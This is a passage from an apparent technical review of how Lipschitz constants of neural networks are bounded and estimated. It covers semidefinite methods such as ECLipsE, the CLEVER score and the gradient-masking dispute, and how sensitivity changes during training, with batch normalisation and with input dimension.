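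The largest network in these tests had 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, again with random weights. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds, and its bound was 91% of the product. With 200 neurons per layer, ECLipsE took 23 minutes and its bound was 77% of the product, but with 300 it did not finish within half an hour. The trained networks were much smaller, with three layers and at most 400 neurons, and all the methods gave similar bounds for them.

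This still seems to be roughly the limit for semidefinite bounds on fully connected networks. The review of scalable methods in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (September 2026) covers ECLipsE, its variants and EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Reaching that optimum can be difficult in practice. Xu and Sivaranjani ran another eigenvalue-based method, LipDiff, on two large GPUs, and for one 50-layer network it returned a bound 2.6 million times the product.

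ECLipsE is still far from able to handle image classifiers of ordinary size. It can handle a convolution only as an explicit matrix, and Xu and Sivaranjani left residual networks to future work. The first convolution of ResNet50 has about 800,000 outputs, so the matrix that ECLipsE would carry forward from that layer alone would occupy about 2.6 terabytes.

### How much of the gain is rescaling?

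The multipliers in LipSDP do two jobs. They account for the slope limits, and they also correct for badly scaled neurons, since a bound with one multiplier per neuron stays the same when someone rescales a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The rescaling test by Kuang and colleagues separates the two, because it leaves the slope limits out and chooses only a scale factor for each of the network's 200 hidden units:

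| Method | Bound | Time | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 26.78 | – | – |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s | 22% |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | 50% |

Kuang and colleagues found that the gap between rescaling and ECLipsE nearly vanished in other settings, such as when the network was trained with an adaptive optimiser. This suggests that much of what semidefinite programs achieve on shallow trained networks depends little on activation patterns.

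The evidence that rescaling is faster than ECLipsE is less convincing. Kuang and colleagues timed their own version of ECLipsE, using a general-purpose solver at a very strict tolerance. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, ECLipsE took less than eight seconds on a random five-layer network with 100 neurons per layer. Rescaling is simpler, but its speed advantage may come mostly from the software used in the comparison.

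### What the biases would add

LipSDP and ECLipsE use only the differences between two inputs, so their bounds, like the product bound, ignore the biases. The earlier network of 100 units with alternating output weights has a Lipschitz constant of 0 or 50, depending on its biases, but LipSDP's bound is 50 in both cases, half the product bound. Because some biases do give a constant of 50, no valid method that ignores biases can give a bound below 50, even with a better solver or more computing time. Kuang and colleagues show that the excess can grow in proportion to the width of a layer and compound from layer to layer, so the semidefinite bound for a deep network may be exponentially too large.

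Exact methods avoid this problem by tracking which inputs produce which pattern. Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Constraints that include the biases link these variables to an actual input within the region, which excludes patterns that no input produces. *ExLipBaB* (2026) describes an algorithm that instead searches the network's linear pieces directly. It computes an upper bound on the slope for a whole group of pieces, splits the group with the highest bound, and repeats. The search ends when the highest remaining bound equals the steepest slope found.

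The hardness results limit both approaches. Forty units that could each be on or off allow up to about a trillion patterns, and good bounds can let a solver skip most of them, but this isn't guaranteed. *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) combines the two approaches. According to Kuang and colleagues, it wraps an exponential-time search around a semidefinite program to reduce the program's looseness. This should improve accuracy on small networks more than it helps the method scale to large ones.

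### Local bounds and the size of the region

Bound propagation uses the biases with less computation. It starts with a region around one input and computes, layer by layer, an interval containing every value each unit can receive. A unit's slope is 1 if its interval is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. For the remaining units, the slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Efficiently computing local Lipschitz constants of neural networks via bound propagation*, Shi and colleagues (2022) carry such bounds backwards through the chain rule to bound the Jacobian over the whole region.

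The same intervals can tighten the bound from a semidefinite program by narrowing the slope limits of the units whose state they determine. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies this to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, and notes that earlier work obtained significantly tighter bounds this way.

The tightness of a local bound depends on how many units the intervals show to be always on or always off. In the earlier 100-unit network, with every bias equal to 1 and the input x = 0.5, every unit is certainly on within a distance of 1, so the slopes cancel and the local bound is exactly 0. Within a distance of 2, the intervals no longer determine whether any unit is on or off. The method must then allow for the worst combination of slopes, and the bound rises to 50, although the function is still constant throughout the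 region.

In deeper networks the intervals also become too wide. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and r, their difference is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −r to r. The next layer starts from this inflated range and adds further error. As the region grows, more units become undecided, until the bound may be no better than a global one.

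A small enough region around a typical input lies within a single linear piece of the network. No unit changes state within it, so the local Lipschitz constant is the norm of the Jacobian at that input. The power method computes this norm easily even for a large network, but the resulting certificate holds only within that piece.

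## How sensitive are trained classifiers near real data?

The largest Jacobian norm measured over many inputs is a lower bound on L, whereas semidefinite programs and products of layer norms give upper bounds. Judged by their Jacobian norms, trained image classifiers are far less sensitive near real images than the products of their layer norms suggest.

But sampling can miss the steepest slope. If the logit gap at an image is 4 and the steepest slope sampling finds nearby is 10, the estimated radius is 0.4. If there is also an undiscovered slope of 100 nearby, the Lipschitz argument supports a radius of only 0.04. Because sampled slopes can make a network look too robust, only upper bounds can certify robustness, although loose ones make the network look too fragile. Semidefinite programs can also give upper bounds for the neighbourhood of a single input, as in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and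 Sivaranjani, 2025). Sampling needs only gradients, so it works on much larger networks.

### Jacobian norms at data points

The simplest estimator is the largest Jacobian norm over a set of real inputs. Khromov and Singh use it to bound what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which is the largest Jacobian norm in the region that real data occupies, including its surroundings:

L ≥ effective constant ≥ largest Jacobian norm in the sample.

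The restriction makes sense because a steep place among images of pure static raises L without endangering any photograph.

Even this simple estimator takes a lot of computation at scale. For an ImageNet classifier, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and there are about 1.2 million training images. Khromov and Singh estimate that a single pass over all the images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used only a sample for ResNet50 and a smaller sample of 50,000 images for a vision transformer.

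Measuring the slope between pairs of inputs avoids derivatives but works badly, because the slope between two points is an average over the line that joins them and hides any short steep stretch. Weng and colleagues tried an older method of this type on a small MNIST network. It estimated that an ℓ2 perturbation of about 9.6 was needed to change an image's classification to a randomly chosen class, but an attack needed only 2.0 on average.

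Some researchers track the average Jacobian norm instead of the largest. If 99 images have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 100, the average is about 2, which is close to the norm at a typical image but far below the Lipschitz constant, which is at least 100. Khromov and Singh warn that the average alone cannot support claims about the constant. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, derive a formula for the Lipschitz constant from a network's depth, width and weight variance, and conclude that wide, shallow networks are more robust. But their formula estimates the norm of one Jacobian with random entries, so it describes the network's sensitivity at a typical input, not its maximum sensitivity.

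### Gradient ascent within a ball

Instead of sampling, one can search for inputs where the function is steep. Luo and colleagues describe the direct approach, which is to maximise the slope by gradient ascent with a standard optimiser. This requires a function with second derivatives. In a ReLU network the Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so the gradient of the slope is zero there and gives the search no direction to follow.

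Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, avoid the problem by searching for a large change in output relative to the change in input. For n test images x₁, …, xₙ and a perturbation budget ε, their estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖∞,

where each maximum is over all x′ᵢ within an ℓ∞ distance of ε from xᵢ. They approximate it with ten steps of gradient ascent, each of size ε/5.

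Each slope is measured between the image and another point in the ball, so the exact maximum for an image would lie between the Jacobian norm at that image and the local Lipschitz constant of the ball. This maximum, M, would also be enough for a certificate, because no perturbation within the budget ε could change any logit gap by more than Mε. However, gradient ascent may not reach the maximum, so the computed value cannot serve as a certificate. The formula also averages over images, so its result does not show how large the slopes are for the most sensitive ones.

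Yang and colleagues do not say whether f gives logits or probabilities, but it almost certainly gives logits. For an ordinarily trained network on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine classes, their estimate is 32,228 with steps of 0.001. Two probability vectors differ by at most 2 in the ℓ1 norm, and a change of 2 over a distance of 0.001 would give a ratio of only 2,000. Like the Lipschitz constant of the logits, the estimate therefore grows when the logits are scaled up, although no label changes.

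### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues tried to correct for the steep places that sampling misses. Their score, CLEVER, is an estimate of the radius within which an image is safe, and it takes four steps:

1. Choose an image x, its predicted class c and a rival class j, and let g be the logit gap F_c − F_j.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5 around x, compute the dual norm of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
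3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a curve to the maxima to estimate the highest value they could ever reach, a. The score is g(x)/a, capped at 5.

The curve comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of a large sample settles into a stable distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. In this family, the probability that a maximum falls below y is

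exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where b and k set the spread and shape. Since the slopes of a Lipschitz function cannot exceed its constant, Weng and colleagues take a as the local constant. The fitted limit can be higher than every slope in the sample, so CLEVER can err in either direction.

In the paper's tests, the reverse Weibull curve was statistically compatible with the maxima for nearly all images. That supports the fit over the range of observed slopes, but a is an extrapolation beyond that range. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because their slope takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece, so the maximum of a large enough sample is the largest of these values.

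CLEVER's estimate also depends on the ball from which it samples. In 150,528 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.0005% of its radius, so nearly every random point is almost exactly 5 from the image. The average ℓ2 scores for ImageNet networks were between 0.13 and 0.62. CLEVER therefore measures slopes at a distance at least eight times the radius it reports, and in practice never samples the region where an attacker would operate.

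Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the perturbations that a strong attack found. Each successful attack is an upper limit on the input-space margin, so a score above it is certainly too high. These are their ℓ2 results for randomly chosen target classes:

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average perturbation found | Images with a score that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
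| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |

The CLEVER scores are of the right size, unlike product bounds for such networks, which are far off. But they rank the three networks in the opposite order to the attack. This may not mean much, because the attack results are close together, but it gives little support for using CLEVER to choose between networks. In an MNIST network whose units had a maximum output, the average score for the least likely class was 3.31, although the attack needed only 2.35.

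In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) added a version of the score for networks with smooth activations. It uses the gradient norm b at the image and the largest curvature a in the ball, which it still estimates by sampling. A perturbation of length r then lowers the gap by at most br + ar²/2. With a gap of 4, b = 5 and a = 2, the gap stays positive up to r = 0.70. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the original score averaged 0.049 and the new one 0.036, while the attack's perturbations averaged 0.264.

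### The dispute over gradient masking

Gradient masking is a state in which a network's gradients are uninformative, so that gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that it defeats CLEVER as well. His counterexample takes a vulnerable network g and rounds every pixel value up to the next of c levels before g receives it:

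f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With 255 levels, the rounding is too fine to see, and the network stays about as vulnerable as before. But the rounding function h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and rates it highly robust.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps isn't Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The resulting function is Lipschitz with a very large constant, and the probability of sampling a ramp falls towards zero as δ shrinks.

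For images, δ has to be extremely small. Each of the 150,528 pixel values has its own staircase, and a sampled gradient is zero only if all of them miss their ramps. With δ = 1/5, the width in Goodfellow's illustration, about a fifth of the pixel values would land on a ramp and have five times their usual derivative, so the sampled gradients would typically be longer than those of g and the score would fall. CLEVER draws 512,000 points for each score, so δ must be below roughly 10⁻¹¹ for every point to miss every ramp. Such a ramp is narrower than the spacing between ordinary 32-bit numbers, so on a computer it becomes a jump again.

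Goodfellow's other argument is about computer arithmetic. Rounding makes every function change in small jumps, so no function a computer evaluates is Lipschitz unless it is constant. This is usually harmless, but a sigmoid unit may saturate until its gradient rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER would then return a high score without warning.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know how the network processes its input. CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and random sampling is likely to reach points outside small regions with masked gradients. For staircase functions, they borrow a technique that runs the rounding step as usual but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. The technique comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whose *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine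 recent defences relied on a form of gradient masking.

Two input transformations that mask gradients did not inflate the scores of a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. For random targets, reducing the colour channels to three bits lowered the average score from 0.356 to 0.262, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.278.

The reply works when the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it. He was concerned about the user who doesn't know, and the experiments do not test that case. They also omit the narrow ramps, where software returns a gradient of zero and the user has no sign that a correction is needed. CLEVER is therefore a reasonable estimate for a network without masked gradients, but it is not a lower bound on the input-space margin.

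### How far can one trust the largest norm in a sample?

Khromov and Singh tested whether their lower bound misses much steeper places near the data. For fully connected networks on MNIST1D, they added the test set and random weighted averages of training and test examples to the points used to compute the bound. The bound barely changed, and it stayed much closer to its original value than to the product bound.

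The ImageNet test was harder. It used a million weighted averages of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet50. The Jacobian norms at these averages were higher than those at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images and unusual MNIST1D inputs also raised the bound only slightly.

These results make it unlikely that the huge gap between ResNet50's product bound and its sampled norms reflects steep places close to typical images, but they don't rule such places out. All mixtures of 1,000 images lie in a space of at most 999 dimensions, less than 1% of the dimensions available to an attacker. Mixing photographs also tends to blur them, whereas an adversarial perturbation adds fine detail. The perturbed CIFAR-10 images do contain such detail, but standard attacks are designed to raise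 the loss, not the Jacobian norm. A dedicated search might find steeper places, and even a doubling of the steepness would halve a certified radius.

### Why sensitivity peaks near decision boundaries

Khromov and Singh use the two-dimensional problem of three overlapping classes to explain why their lower bound is tight. The network is steepest near its decision boundaries, which run close to the training points, so the steepest slope at the training points is nearly the steepest slope anywhere.

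The logit gap can be steep near real data partly because it has to change sign between examples of different classes. If two examples lie 4 apart and have gaps of 10 and −10, the average slope between them is 5, so the slope must reach at least 5 somewhere. If they lie only 0.4 apart with the same gaps, it must reach at least 50. Overlapping classes contain many such close pairs, and the boundary has to pass between them.

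The sensitivity of the probabilities would peak at the boundary even without close pairs. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap. That factor is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A linear classifier's probabilities are therefore steepest at the boundary, although its logits are equally steep everywhere.

It is less clear how sharp the peak is for real images. Adversarial perturbations push images towards or across a boundary, so a sharp peak should have made the Jacobian norms of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images considerably larger. Either the logits are not much steeper at the boundary, or the training set already contains images close enough to the boundary to produce the maximum norm.

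### Do local estimates predict robust accuracy?

For each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, Yang and colleagues trained ten networks with different methods. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. They measured each network's sensitivity with their ratio, and its robust accuracy under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn. Their results give the rank correlations below between low sensitivity and robust accuracy. A value of 1 means that the less sensitive of any two networks is always more robust, and 0 means no relationship.

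| Dataset | All ten networks | The seven most robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller architecture | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| MNIST, larger architecture | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SVHN | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The estimate separates fragile networks from robust ones well, but it is much worse at ranking the robust ones. With seven networks, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be chance, and Yang and colleagues trained each network only once.

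There are also large individual exceptions. On Restricted ImageNet, one network had an estimate of 887 and a robust accuracy of 61%, while another had 2,145 and 79%. In a published review of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer pointed to this and similar cases and found the experiments unpersuasive.

The estimate leaves out the logit margin, so some exceptions are to be expected. A network can be twice as steep and just as robust if its margins are twice as large. The least sensitive of the smaller MNIST networks had an estimate of 2.9, but its robust accuracy was 93.5%, lower than that of six steeper networks. It also made more mistakes on unperturbed images than any of the others, so small margins may be the reason. Dividing each image's margin by the network's slope near that image, as CLEVER does, would be a fairer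 test.

Comparisons across datasets are even weaker. One MNIST network and one SVHN network both had a Lipschitz estimate of about 23, but robust accuracy was 81% for the MNIST network and 47% for the SVHN network, even though the attacker's budget on SVHN was less than a third as large.

Finally, part of the correlation comes from the method, because the estimate and the attack both use gradient ascent within the same ball, one to change the logits and the other to change the label. If masked gradients stop both searches early, a vulnerable network will have a low estimate and a high measured robust accuracy, so the two measures will agree even though both are wrong.

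## How do layer norms and sensitivity change during training?

Classifiers usually become far more sensitive to their inputs as they train. Part of this increase is a change of scale, which scales up the logits and the Lipschitz constant together without changing any predicted label. The rest comes from changes in the shape of the function, and only these changes can make the network more or less robust.

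### Why cross-entropy keeps the weights growing

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes and a logit margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it. An input with a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.018, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.0003. For a misclassified input with a margin of −1, doubling the logits raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13, so misclassified inputs limit the scale of the logits early in training. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

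A ReLU network can increase its scale simply by enlarging its weights. Take a network with k weight matrices and no biases, and multiply every matrix by c > 0. Since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), each layer passes on the factors it receives and adds one of its own, so

f(x) becomes cᵏ · f(x).

The order of the logits stays the same at every input, and so does every label. The logit margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow by cᵏ, which leaves the certified radius m / (√2 · L) unchanged. Small changes compound quickly: making each matrix 10% larger multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 1.6 in a network with five matrices and by 117 in one with fifty. (With biases, the same thing happens if the bias of layer i grows by cⁱ.)

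A rising Lipschitz constant therefore means little until one compares it with the margins.

### Dividing out the scale

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide each logit margin by a measure of the network's scale. For n training examples, their normalised margin is

m(x) / (R · ‖X‖₂ / n),

where ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all training inputs. The spectral complexity R is the product bound times a correction factor:

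R = (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_k‖) · (Σᵢ (sᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

sᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i. Scaling a layer scales sᵢ and ‖Wᵢ‖ equally, so the correction factor stays the same. R then grows by a factor of cᵏ, as the margin does, so their ratio doesn't change.

The formula comes from a theorem that bounds test error. With high probability, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin below a threshold γ, plus a term that grows with R/γ. Large margins are therefore reassuring only if they do not come from larger weights.

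Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without any regularisation. The product bound kept growing after the network had fitted every training example, although the gap between test and training error had levelled off. The distribution of normalised margins stabilised, so much of the late growth in the product bound reflected a change in the scale of the network's outputs.

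Normalising the margins also separated easy tasks from hard ones. The raw margins looked similar whether the network had learned CIFAR-10's true labels or random ones, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, did not visibly improve the normalised margins.

Because it contains the product bound, the normalised margin still has that bound's weaknesses, including its dependence on how individual units are scaled.

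### How much sensitivity grows

Khromov and Singh followed both the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm at the training points while fully connected ReLU networks learned MNIST1D with cross-entropy. From initialisation to convergence, the two bounds grew by these factors:

| Width of hidden layers | Largest Jacobian norm | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

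Both bounds rose during training, then seemed to level off. The wider network's slope increased 40-fold. At least for sensitivity, this is hard to reconcile with the way theorists often treat very wide networks, as if training hardly moved them from their initial state. The product bound would not have shown most of this growth, because its ratio to the measured slope fell by a factor of four. The bound must therefore have been at least about four times too large at the start.

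The scale of the logits cannot explain all of the growth, because Khromov and Singh found similar behaviour with squared loss. This loss penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so inflating the logits indefinitely does not reduce it. The network must still become steep between close examples of different classes. They also confirmed the upward trend for ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. But they did not divide the slopes by the margins, so the growth factors do not show how much robustness the networks lost, if any.

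### What optimisation theory adds

In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still call the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training an open problem. Existing theory mostly provides upper bounds. Khromov and Singh derive one that grows in proportion to BηT, where B is an upper limit on the size of the loss gradients, η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. The bound limits how fast the constant can grow, but does not show that it will grow.

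Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025) model this growth in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*. They treat stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, as a continuous random process, and derive how the logarithm of the product bound changes during training. The average gradient raises a layer's norm if its update strengthens the direction the layer already stretches most. Differences between batches make the norm fluctuate and also push it upwards on average.

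Noise pushes the spectral norm up on average because the norm is the layer's largest stretch. Suppose a layer stretches two perpendicular directions by a factor of 1 each, and noise raises or lowers the first stretch by 0.1 with equal probability. The norm either rises to 1.1 or stays at 1, so its average rises to 1.05 even though the noise averages zero. The effect is strongest when the largest stretches are nearly equal.

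Near convergence, the average gradient almost vanishes, but noise can keep pushing the product bound up. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) concludes that the bound then grows without limit. In a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was still rising after 344,370 steps, or 1,766 passes through the data. The noise term was typically about a tenth as large as the gradient term, but its effect accumulated. A positive noise term does not by itself imply unlimited growth, because it could shrink fast enough for its total effect to stay finite. One long run cannot rule that out. The true Lipschitz constant also need not grow when the product bound does.

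Decaying the learning rate can stop the growth. *Step by Step* (2025) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, the trained network's Lipschitz constant stays at a chosen level if the learning rate eventually decays at a prescribed rate. Training can first run at a constant rate for long enough to approach a stationary point of the loss. The BηT bound suggests that this works because bounded gradients can move the weights only a finite distance if the learning rates of all future steps have a finite sum.

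### Width and label noise

The number of parameters also affects how steep a trained network is. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The product bound and the largest and average Jacobian norms rose with width up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training set, and then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent.

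A plausible explanation is that a network at the threshold has just enough capacity to fit every training point, so its function must bend sharply wherever the fit requires it. A larger network can fit the data with many different functions, and training tends to find a smoother one. The networks' scale might also differ with width, but the pattern appears with squared loss too, so scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also give an upper bound on how much predictions vary between random initialisations, and this bound increases with the square of the Lipschitz constant. The bound is consistent with sensitivity causing the higher test loss but does not prove that it does.

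Wrong labels make the task harder because the network must separate similar images that have arbitrary labels. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of CIFAR-10's labels and found that sensitivity rose with the amount of noise until the network could no longer memorise the labels, then fell. If labels of 1 and −1 are random and the network cannot memorise any of them, its best prediction is 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that a network has learned very little. Larger networks could memorise more noise before sensitivity began to fall, and very wide ones fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

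### Training past the lowest test loss

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. Without strong adversarial training, the cross-entropy loss on test images reached its minimum after roughly 40 to 50 passes through the data and then rose, while the test error kept falling. Training past this minimum improved accuracy slightly, but it considerably enlarged the gradients of the loss at test images and made the network more vulnerable to attack. Stopping at the lowest test loss therefore acted as a mild defence.

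The same gradients shrank at training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to something like their initial gradients away from the training points, including a dependence on input dimension. But a change of scale alone would also drive the two sets of gradients apart. With two classes, the slope of the loss is the slope of the logit gap times 1 − p, the probability of the wrong class. Suppose the gap has a slope of 10 at both a well-fitted training image and a misclassified test image, and all logits then double:

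| Image | Logit margin | Slope of the gap | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, before | 4 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Training, after | 8 | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Test, before | −1 | 10 | 1.31 | 7.3 |
| Test, after | −2 | 20 | 2.13 | 17.6 |

The training loss and its gradient fall while the test loss and its gradient rise, even though no predicted label changes. Gradients of the loss are therefore a poor measure of how the shape of the network's function changes during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling the weights affects the loss but not the predicted labels.

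The increase in successful attacks is better evidence of a change in the shape of the network's function, because rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundary. Unless the attack worked better on larger logits, some test images ended up closer to the boundary. The evidence comes from one family of networks and very small perturbations, of at most 0.08% of the pixel range, so the harm from late training could well differ for other networks or larger perturbations.

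### What batch normalisation changes

These convolutional networks also used batch normalisation. During training, it subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division cancels any common factor in the preceding weights, so doubling them doesn't change the output. In a plain chain of such layers, only the last normalisation and whatever follows it control the size of the logits.

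For the same reason, small weights no longer guarantee low sensitivity. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, consider a whole batch as the network's input, with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer applies an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then divides every column by its length. They proved that for any width of at least 2, there are positive constants C and γ such that, at every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives

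L ≥ C · e^(γm).

The proof compares two almost identical batches. In one, the columns are linearly dependent, so at least one feature is a weighted sum of the others. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and rescaling columns cannot remove this dependence. In the other batch, the columns are only nearly dependent, and suitable weights bring them closer to perpendicular with each layer. The outputs are therefore a fixed distance apart, however close the inputs were. Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to mean subtraction and ReLUs, and show that a linear classifier on top can turn this separation into a change of label.

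Normalisation amplifies small differences because it divides by the standard deviation. If a feature has the values δ and −δ in a batch of two examples, its standard deviation is δ, so the values become 1 and −1 however small δ is. Software limits this amplification by adding a small constant to the variance, commonly 0.00001, so one layer can multiply a tiny difference by at most about 316. But two such layers in a row can multiply it by up to 100,000, even if the weights between them leave their input unchanged.

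This is a worst case. In a numerical test with two features, the constructed pairs of batches separated exponentially with depth, whereas random nearby pairs showed almost no such separation. A trained network in ordinary use also normalises with averages stored during training rather than with the current batch, so each normalisation is a fixed rescaling and the theorem does not apply to it.

The experiments on images test a looser version of the idea, because the theorem concerns dependence between features across a batch, not between the rows and columns of one image. Soleymani and colleagues treat a single image as a matrix of pixels and note that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of it. They predicted that noise which introduces new patterns would do more harm than noise of equal size which only changes the strength of existing ones. A 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10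 and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST behaved as predicted. But noise that shifted entire rows or columns was also harmful, although it often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation often kept their accuracy under very weak noise but lost it more abruptly as the noise grew, while networks without it declined gradually. Batch normalisation therefore seems to affect how these networks fail, but the experiment used random noise and doesn't measure how close the nearest adversarial example is.

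## What changes with the norm and the number of input dimensions?

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. Spectral norms limit a network's sensitivity to changes of a given ℓ2 length, but attacks are often limited in ℓ∞ norm instead, which allows a small change to every pixel. The two constants can differ by a factor of up to √d, where d is the number of input values. A network with a small ℓ2 constant may therefore have a much larger ℓ∞ constant, especially if its input images are large.

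### The dual-norm rule

Let g be the gradient of the loss at an input. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

As in the earlier example with the gradient (3, −4), an ℓ∞ attacker can make every term positive, so the absolute values add up and the loss rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. For a general ℓp budget, Hölder's inequality gives

g · δ ≤ ‖δ‖_p · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

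and some δ always attains equality. An attack of size ε in the ℓp norm therefore raises the loss by about ε‖g‖_q. The same rule holds for a logit gap, and in a ReLU network it is exact for the gap as long as the perturbation stays within one linear piece.

Random noise changes the loss much less than an attack of the same size, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. Suppose every entry of the gradient has size 0.01 and the input is a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 raises the loss by 0.96. Noise that moves each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically changes the loss by 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 55.

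The rule ignores curvature, but it works well for small attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, then attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, regardless of the training method.

### Why vulnerability grows as √d at initialisation

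Whether larger images are harder to protect depends on how the gradient changes with the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues begin with a single linear unit that receives every pixel value. Common initialisations keep the typical size of its output the same for any d by giving its weights a variance of about 1/d, so each weight has a typical size of 1/√d.

A fair comparison between norms also needs equivalent budgets. A perturbation that changes every value by ε has an ℓp norm of ε · d^(1/p), so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale the budgets this way. If every weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, the dual-norm rule gives:

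| Attack norm | Budget | Dual norm of the gradient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε | √d | ε√d |
| ℓ2 | ε√d | 1 | ε√d |
| ℓ1 | εd | 1/√d | ε√d |

The change is the same in every norm. If the input values have a typical size of 1, the output also has a typical size of 1, whatever the number of input dimensions d. Changing each value by 0.01 can move the output by 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 3.9 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. The attack gets stronger as d increases, but the typical margin does not grow to match.

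Ian Goodfellow and others had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d because they treated the size of the weights as fixed. The weights would have to shrink as 1/d to stop the growth. The result also depends on scaling the budget with d. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget there would be no growth, because the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not depend on d.

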